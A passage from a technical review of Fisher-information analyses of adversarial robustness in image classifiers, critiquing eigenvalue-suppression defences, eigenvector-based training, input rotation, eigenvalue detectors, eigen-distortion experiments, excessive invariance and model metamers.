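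The formulas do not clearly support the theoretical ranking either. If every weight matrix has norm 1, the bound on the Jacobian is 1 for VGG16, 128 for ResNet-18, over 100 million for ViT-B/16 and about 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet-121, which would make VGG16 the most robust. Other norms could change the order, but the ranking does not use the networks' actual norms. Bounds this loose are also weak evidence about trained networks.

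An appendix connects λ_max to randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and guarantees that the most common answer stays the same within a certain radius. It derives an upper bound on the expected radius that is proportional to √λ_max. Taken at face value, this bound implies that flatter networks get smaller guarantees, which contradicts the paper's thesis. However, the derivation is unsound because it uses the same two symbols first for the probabilities of the top two classes and then for the outputs before and after a perturbation.

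Measuring robustness with the metric can also take longer than running an attack. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, estimating λ_max took about three times as long as running PGD. A version that needs only the network's outputs was faster, but its estimates were about 200 to 1,000 times too low because it samples random directions in pixel space.

### Suppressing the largest eigenvalue

The most direct defence is to add λ_max to the training loss. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, started from this idea but made two substitutions to keep the computation manageable. They replaced G with the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities themselves, which is diagonal with entries 1/pᵢ. They then replaced its largest eigenvalue with its trace. The loss becomes

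L + μ Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

where L is the usual loss and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first substitution removes the Jacobian, so the penalty depends only on confidence, not on how the output responds to the input. It pushes the probabilities towards being equal. With two classes, the penalty is 1/(p(1−p)) and λ_max is p(1−p)‖∇m‖², where m is the logit margin. Reducing the penalty therefore raises λ_max if the slope of the margin stays the same.

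The same thing happens in the linear classifier with logits ax₁ and 0 when the slope a changes. At x₁ = 1, lowering a from 10 to 2.4 cuts the penalty from about 22,000 to 13 and raises λ_max from 0.0045 to 0.44, but the decision boundary doesn't move.

Shen and colleagues compare their method with label smoothing. With ten classes and a smoothing strength α, label smoothing trains a network towards a probability of 1 − 0.9α for the correct class and 0.1α for each of the others. They argue that their method has a mathematical justification that label smoothing lacks, but in practice the two are very similar. For a single image with μ = 0.02, a value they used on MNIST, their loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.31 and each other class about 0.08. Label smoothing with α = 0.77 has the same target, although α = 0.1 is a more common choice.

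The defence worked well against the attack it was based on. On MNIST, with a Euclidean budget of 6 and μ = 0.022, the one-step spectral attack fooled the network on fewer than 10% of images, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.8%. Three other one-step attacks had fooling rates above 60% at the same budget, with μ = 0.02. Misclassified inputs therefore still existed within the budget, but the top eigenvector had become a poor way to find them.

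There is better evidence of a modest benefit. Shen and colleagues ran nine attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and all nine needed larger perturbations against the defended network. For PGD, the largest change to any pixel rose on average from 0.073 to 0.110. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the reported distance rose from 0.00145 to 0.00204. These two distances are far too small to be Euclidean lengths on MNIST and look like mean squared changes per pixel. If so, the typical Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from about 1.07 to 1.26, or 19%.

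### Penalising changes in the output

TRADES, a widely used training method, adds to the usual loss the largest KL divergence between the outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy within the budget. For a small Euclidean budget ε, this divergence is about ½ε²λ_max, so TRADES roughly penalises λ_max, which depends on the Jacobian. For larger budgets, the divergence measures the actual change in the output, including changes caused by curvature, kinks or directions that are null only at the original image.

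*Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) replaces the KL divergence with the Fisher–Rao distance. For small steps, the KL divergence is about half the squared distance, so the two are equivalent. They differ when an attack changes the output a lot. If the original output is (0.99, 0.01) and a perturbation reduces the first probability to 0.01, the KL divergence is 4.5 and the Fisher–Rao distance is 2.74. If the perturbation reduces that probability to one in a million, the divergence triples to 13.6 but the distance rises only to 2.94. The Fisher–Rao penalty therefore puts less weight on images that the network already gets badly wrong.

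The partial isometry of Shi-Garrier and colleagues sets a target of 1 for every non-zero eigenvalue instead of pushing the eigenvalues down. A network can't meet this target just by becoming more confident, because that would make the eigenvalues too small.

### Training along the top eigenvector

Wei and colleagues compared six training methods on the same architecture and measured λ_max and accuracy under attack. Their main method, structured confidence perturbation (SCP), finds the top eigenvector of G for each training image, changes every input value by 8/255 according to the sign of the eigenvector's entry, and trains on both the original and the perturbed image. They compute the eigenvector from a much smaller matrix, with one row per class, to avoid handling G itself.

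Unlike the spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues, the published SCP algorithm does not check which sign of the eigenvector raises the loss. Some of its training examples may therefore be easier than the originals.

The paper's second method, single-point perturbation (SPP), takes several gradient steps that increase the sum of the usual loss and the KL divergence from the original output, without using eigenvectors. The other four methods are TRADES and training on examples from PGD, MI-FGSM or PI-FGSM (the last two are variants of the fast gradient sign attack). The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for AutoAttack.

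| Training method | Median λ_max | Images with λ_max of at most 0.1 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.029 | 56.1% | 82.69% | 70.47% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 49.0% | 81.90% | 70.15% |
| PI-FGSM | 0.133 | 47.8% | 82.61% | 64.22% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 47.6% | 78.87% | 62.37% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.226 | 43.4% | 81.92% | 64.11% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 40.9% | 80.72% | 64.93% |

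The two methods with the smallest λ_max are also the most accurate under attack. Across all six methods, the rank correlation between small λ_max and high accuracy is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A random ordering of six methods would give a correlation at least this high about one time in eight.

The agreement also comes entirely from Wei and colleagues' own two methods. Among the other four methods, the correlation is −0.4. TRADES has the largest λ_max of all six, but among these four it has the best accuracy under attack and loses the smallest share of its correct predictions.

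SCP's median λ_max is a quarter of SPP's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.32 percentage points higher, or 32 of the 10,000 test images. Under a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack, SPP is more accurate, at 60.3% compared with SCP's 55.3%. SCP trains against the direction that λ_max measures, so it isn't surprising that λ_max fell further than vulnerability to other attacks.

The median also exaggerates the difference between SCP and SPP. Under SCP, 45% of images have a λ_max below 0.01 and 44% have one above 0.1. Because so few images lie in between, moving a small share of images from one side to the other changes the median a lot. The share of images at or below 0.1 differs by only seven percentage points between the two.

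Confidence alone could produce the whole range of medians in the table. In the linear classifier with logits ax₁ and 0, doubling a from 3.8 to 7.6 lowers λ_max at x₁ = 1 from 0.31 to 0.029, nearly the same as the drop from TRADES to SCP. Confidence rises from 0.978 to 0.9995, but the decision boundary does not move. Wei and colleagues do not separate the effects of confidence and the Jacobian, so the fall in λ_max could come from either.

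The gains in accuracy are harder to dismiss, because AutoAttack includes an attack whose loss does not change when the logits are rescaled, so greater confidence alone would not defeat it. With the deeper ResNet-50, SCP reached 72.50% under AutoAttack and SPP 70.99%, while the best of the eight established methods reached 67.79%. Attacks computed on other networks also did slightly less damage to a DenseNet trained with SCP, which kept 94.2% to 94.7% of its correct predictions. These results don't show that eigenvectors are responsible, since SPP achieves most of the same gain without them.

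SCP did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and SPP had the higher clean accuracy with all three ResNets. Both methods, like their competitors, performed much worse on ViT-B/16. Wei and colleagues attribute this partly to the transformer's noisy gradients. The average size of its input gradient varied from batch to batch by 35% of the mean, compared with 25% for ResNet-18 and 27% for DenseNet-121.

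### Rotating the inputs

Naddeo, Bouaynaya and Shterenberg, in *An Information Geometric Perspective to Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, try to hide the top eigenvector instead of shrinking its eigenvalue. They multiply every image by a secret random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the input space, and train the network on the rotated images, which look like noise to a person. If the network learned the same function as before in the rotated coordinates, its input Fisher matrix would be QGQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as G but rotated eigenvectors.

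However, the complete classifier includes the rotation. An attacker changes the original image, and the rotation applies to that change too. In the original pixel coordinates, the matrix is Qᵀ(QGQᵀ)Q = G, so the vulnerable directions are the same as before. The defence depends on the attacker not knowing Q and computing the attack on a different network. Keeping Q secret may not be enough, because an attacker who can see the output probabilities can estimate their gradients by changing the image slightly and observing how the probabilities change.

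The experiments used perturbations 0.3 times as long as the image and measured the fooling rate, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign attack had a fooling rate of 25% with rotation and 49% with the eigenvalue suppression of Shen and colleagues. For the spectral attack, the rates were 24% and 38%. Rotation also lowered clean accuracy from 93.27% to 76.82%, probably because convolutional networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related. Naddeo and colleagues compare Q to an encryption key but do not test an attacker who knows Q.

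### Detecting attacks from eigenvalues

The metric might also help flag suspicious inputs. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the 20 largest eigenvalues of G to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary and randomly perturbed ones. At most nine of the 20 eigenvalues can be non-zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the other eleven contain only rounding errors.

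They scored the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC was between 93% and 99% for five attacks on MNIST, and between 80% and 99% on CIFAR-10. When they trained the detector on one attack and tested it on another, the AUC on MNIST stayed above 89%.

Many attacks stop soon after crossing the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure and λ_max is large. The detector may therefore be partly detecting low confidence, but this can't explain every result. For an iterative gradient attack on MNIST, a detector based on the network's uncertainty had an AUC of 25%, which means the network was usually less uncertain about the adversarial images than about the harmless ones. The eigenvalue detector still reached 99%, possibly because unusually small eigenvalues also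 indicate that an image is adversarial.

An attacker who knows about the detector could look for adversarial inputs with ordinary eigenvalues. In the linear classifier with logits 10x₁ and 0, λ_max is 0.0045 at x₁ = 1 and 25 at the boundary. An attack that starts at x₁ = 1 and stops at the boundary is easy to detect. Continuing to x₁ = −1 doubles the size of the perturbation, but λ_max is 0.0045 again there, so no detector based on eigenvalues could distinguish that input from the original. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner that bypassed earlier detectors by adjusting the attack's objective, but they did not try such an attack on their own detector.

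Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, instead built a detector from the parameter Fisher matrix computed for one input at a time. A large matrix means that the input would still change the weights' fit considerably, which they treat as a sign of an unusual input. To avoid computing the full matrix, they used its trace or its value along a single direction in weight space. The detector's AUC was 0.92 to 0.94 on MNIST, 0.77 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 to 0.86 on a set of fruit photographs with 116 classes.

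This matrix also contains the factor B, so it shrinks at confident predictions just as G does. Martin and Elster used only the fast gradient sign attack and a ten-step version with momentum, neither of which was designed to evade the detector. The high AUCs in both papers therefore apply to attackers who don't know that a detector exists.

### Separating robustness from confidence

A control could show how much of a difference in λ_max between networks comes from confidence. Dividing all of a network's logits by a constant changes its confidence but not its predicted class for any input, so its true robustness stays the same. Without any retraining, one could choose a constant for each of Wei and colleagues' six networks so that all six have the same average confidence, and then measure λ_max again. If SCP still had the smallest λ_max, its training would have flattened the network in a way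 that confidence cannot explain.

Individual images still differ after the average is matched. The logit margin divided by the length of its gradient avoids this problem, but it only estimates the distance to the boundary. This estimate needs checking against attacks that use logit differences and search for the shortest successful perturbation. Shen and colleagues use some attacks of this kind.

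Eigenvalue suppression should be compared with label smoothing that produces the same confidence. A detector based on the metric should be compared with one that uses only the output probabilities, and the two should be tested against an attack designed to evade both at once.

A defence could lower λ_max and remain vulnerable to perturbations along directions that start out null, and none of these experiments would detect it. To test for this, one could measure how much of each shortest successful perturbation lies in the kernel at the original image, before and after training.

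## Null directions and human perception

In the failures discussed so far, a small change to the input changes the output. A classifier can also fail by keeping the same output when the correct answer changes. For example, someone might edit a picture of a 3 into a clear 5, and the classifier might still answer "3" with the same confidence. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

The logistic classifier with logits 2x₁ + x₂ and 0 can have this fault. Suppose the correct class is 1 when x₁ is larger than x₂, and 2 otherwise. If x₂ is smaller than x₁ in absolute value in every training input, the classifier labels them all correctly. At (0.5, 0.386), the correct class is 1. A step of 0.085 along the null direction (−1, 2) reaches the line x₁ = x₂, beyond which the correct class is 2. The classifier's probability for class 1 stays at 0.8 along this direction, and the classifier's decision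 boundary is 0.62 away.

The infinitesimal and finite-step readings of the prediction both hold here, at any distance. The safety reading fails because the output should have changed but could not. G depends only on the network, so it is not enough to determine which null directions are harmless. That also requires an outside judge of the correct answer, who for images is usually a person.

### Eigen-distortions

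Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, tested whether people notice the changes to which a network hardly responds. They looked at the outputs of a network's layers, called features, instead of its class probabilities. An image always produces the same features, so they assumed that Gaussian noise of equal size affects each one. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a noisy response r is then −½‖r − f(x)‖², where f(x) is the list of features. The Fisher matrix becomes

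F = J_fᵀJ_f

where J_f is the Jacobian of the features. An observer who sees only the noisy features cannot reliably detect a distortion along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ until its size reaches some multiple of 1/√λ. The model therefore predicts that the top eigenvector is the most noticeable distortion and the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue the least noticeable. These two are the eigen-distortions.

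Berardino and colleagues computed each model's predicted most and least noticeable distortions for six photographs. In each trial, a participant saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. Each distortion had 120 trials at varying strengths, and the detection threshold was the strength at which the participant chose correctly 75% of the time. A model scored well if the threshold for its predicted least noticeable distortion was much higher than the threshold for its predicted most noticeable one.

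Ten people took this test for six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Early layers predicted their thresholds better than deep layers did. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable became easier to see with depth, as they should, but those predicted to be least noticeable generally did too. The deep layers were therefore insensitive to some changes that people see easily. Only the deepest of the six layers has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so it is the only one that must have exact null directions. These are also null directions of G, because a step that doesn't change a layer's features to first order doesn't change the logits to first order either.

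The best predictions came from much simpler models of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. These models include gain control, which divides each response by a measure of the activity around it. Berardino and colleagues fitted the full version, which has 12 parameters, and a four-layer convolutional network, which has 436,908, to people's ratings of distorted images. The network predicted ratings held back from training slightly better, with a correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.82. But the models with gain control were much better than the network, and better than every layer of VGG16, at predicting how 19 people judged eigen-distortions.

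The experiment used only six photographs, and its thresholds are for changes that are only just visible. A person can also notice a change without classifying the image differently, and a good classifier's output should stay the same under many visible changes, such as a shift in lighting. The experiment shows that VGG16's deep layers are a poor model of human sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the network was insensitive to anything relevant to the class.

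### Feature noise and class probabilities

The Gaussian matrix F can differ greatly from G, even when the features are the logits themselves. The classifier with logits x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃ and x₃ has the null direction (0, 0, 1) under G but none under F, because moving in that direction raises all the logits equally, which changes the features but not the class probabilities. F also doesn't shrink as the prediction becomes more confident. With logits 20x₁ and 0, the largest eigenvalue of F is 400 at every input.

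Some evidence suggests that training brings the two kinds of matrix closer together. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) found that a Fisher matrix based on neural activity came to match one based on class membership, but only in toy models and on MNIST.

Repeating the eigen-distortion experiment with G would not settle the matter, because thousands of directions share the smallest eigenvalue. Berardino and colleagues find the least noticeable distortion by power iteration with F − λ_max I, where I is the identity matrix, starting from white noise. With G in place of F, this procedure would return the starting noise with its small component outside the kernel removed. People's detection thresholds would then be those for ordinary noise, whichever network was tested. A better test would search the kernel for the change that people find easiest to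 see.

### Principal distortions

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the approach to compare many models with only two distortions per image. Let d(v) = √(vᵀFv) be a model's sensitivity to a distortion v. For a pair of distortions u and v, each model has a score

log(d(u)/d(v))

The principal distortions are the pair for which this score varies most across the models. Multiplying all of a model's sensitivities by a constant doesn't change its score. An experimenter can calculate a person's score from the ratio of two detection thresholds, so each image requires only two measurements, compared with two per model for eigen-distortions.

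On 100 ImageNet photographs, AlexNet's late layers were more sensitive to changes in textured regions, and ResNet-50's to changes in smooth regions. Training on images with altered textures did not remove this difference. When the comparison included adversarially trained versions of both networks, the principal distortions mostly separated the networks by training method rather than by architecture. The ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, and the adversarially trained ones to smooth colour changes and shading around edges.

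Adversarial training therefore changes which directions a network is sensitive to, as well as how sensitive it is. This study does not show whether those directions become more like those of humans, because its only comparison with people was an informal look at the distortions from four models of early vision. The score also cannot be used at exact null directions, where d(v) is zero and the logarithm is infinite.

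### Identical probabilities for different pictures

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found changes that clearly matter for the class but leave the classifier's output the same. The researchers built an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs and loses no information. The first C outputs serve as logits for the C classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

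The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, and therefore the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. They also used a gradient-based search to find pictures with approximately matching logits for an ordinary ResNet-152.

On MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues turned one digit into another by keeping the logits fixed and gradually changing the network's other outputs. Every image along such a path has the same logits, so both digits lie on the same leaf. This is stronger evidence than the walks into noise because the end point has a correct class, as in level set traversal. They did not ask people to label the images, but they did not limit the size of the changes, and the differences are easy to see.

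They blame the usual training loss, which gives a network no reason to use every clue to the class if a few are enough. To test this, they added to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position gave away the class. A ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the extra pixel. It had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the shape of the digit.

As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the outputs that the first one does not use, and they train the network to make those predictions fail. This moves information about the class into the logits. It lowered the invertible network's test error from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still far from solving the problem.

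### Digits that change class within the budget

Excessive invariance is easy to find when perturbations can be any size, since any misclassified test image is an example. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) therefore looked for perturbations within the size limits that researchers use to test robustness. They define an invariance-based adversarial example as a perturbation within these limits that changes the input's correct class but not its predicted class.

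For each of 100 MNIST digits, the researchers searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the digit gave it the same new label.

The table also shows how often two networks gave the new answer when people had switched to it. One network had no defence, and the other was trained on perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

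| Change to the digit | Attacks that changed people's answer | Undefended network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, edited by hand | 88% | – | – |

Only the row for 0.3 tests the adversarially trained network within its own limit. The network agreed with people on none of the digits in that row, though there were few of them.

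The clearest result came from a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, and it guarantees more about the predicted class than any null direction could because it covers every direction up to a fixed distance, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

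Tramèr and colleagues did not compute G, so their results don't show how much of each change lay in the kernel.

### The claimed tradeoff

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training for robustness within a fixed distance cannot prevent both kinds of error: changing the answer when the correct class stays the same, and keeping the answer when the correct class changes. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different correct class. The usual norms match human perception poorly, so some changes larger than ε* leave the correct class unchanged. A network trained to resist only changes smaller than ε* may still misclassify images altered in this way. A network that resists changes larger than ε* must keep its old answer even when the correct class has changed.

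Their experiments support this. As they raised the perturbation budget used in training on MNIST from 0 to 0.4 per pixel, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less and less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 matched them less often than an undefended network did. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

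The word "fundamental" in the title is too strong if it refers to classifiers in general, because a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error. The argument applies to a training goal that treats every change of a given size as harmless. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images raised agreement with people, although networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

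The budgets on MNIST are also large. A change of 0.4 is 40% of the brightness range, while the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is about 3%. The problem is smaller on CIFAR-10 but remains. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small human study that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. Their best network was 74% accurate under AutoAttack, so changed labels could explain at most about 10 of its 26 percentage points of error.

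### Model metamers

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made images that play the same role for a neural network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched its activations for a natural image. The activations at all later layers then nearly match too. The researchers kept only metamers that the network put in the same class as the natural image.

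The experiments used 400 images and had about 20 participants each. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and assigned it to one of 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from early layers, but for the latest layers of ordinary networks their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%), and many of the pictures looked like noise. Networks trained without class labels and networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

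Metamers are weaker evidence about leaves than the pictures from the invertible network. The network's responses to a metamer and to the original image match only approximately, so the two may not lie on the same leaf. A metamer that looks like noise also has no correct class, so the network's error is to classify it confidently when people would not classify it at all, rather than to call a 5 a 3.

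Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, though not as easy as natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. On MNIST, adversarial training made excessive invariance worse. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things, so a network can improve on one and get worse on the other. Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change and look only at the predicted class, while metamers match a whole layer of activations at any distance from the original image.

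Robustness predicted recognisability poorly. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise an ordinary network's late-layer metamers, and their success closely predicted human success. Many of these invariances are therefore specific to one network and not needed for the task. In line with this, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once can be recognisable even for late layers.

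*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) started from real images instead of noise and added large perturbations that kept the network's answer correct. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean length 16, a ResNet-18 stayed 100% accurate with a confidence of about 1. In a pilot study with five participants, people gave only one correct answer out of 12 (8%). They were right 5% of the time on images with ordinary noise of the same length, so the pilot gives no sign that these perturbations confuse people more than ordinary noise does. An adversarially trained network, which kept 45% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, was no better at changing its answer when the object had disappeared.
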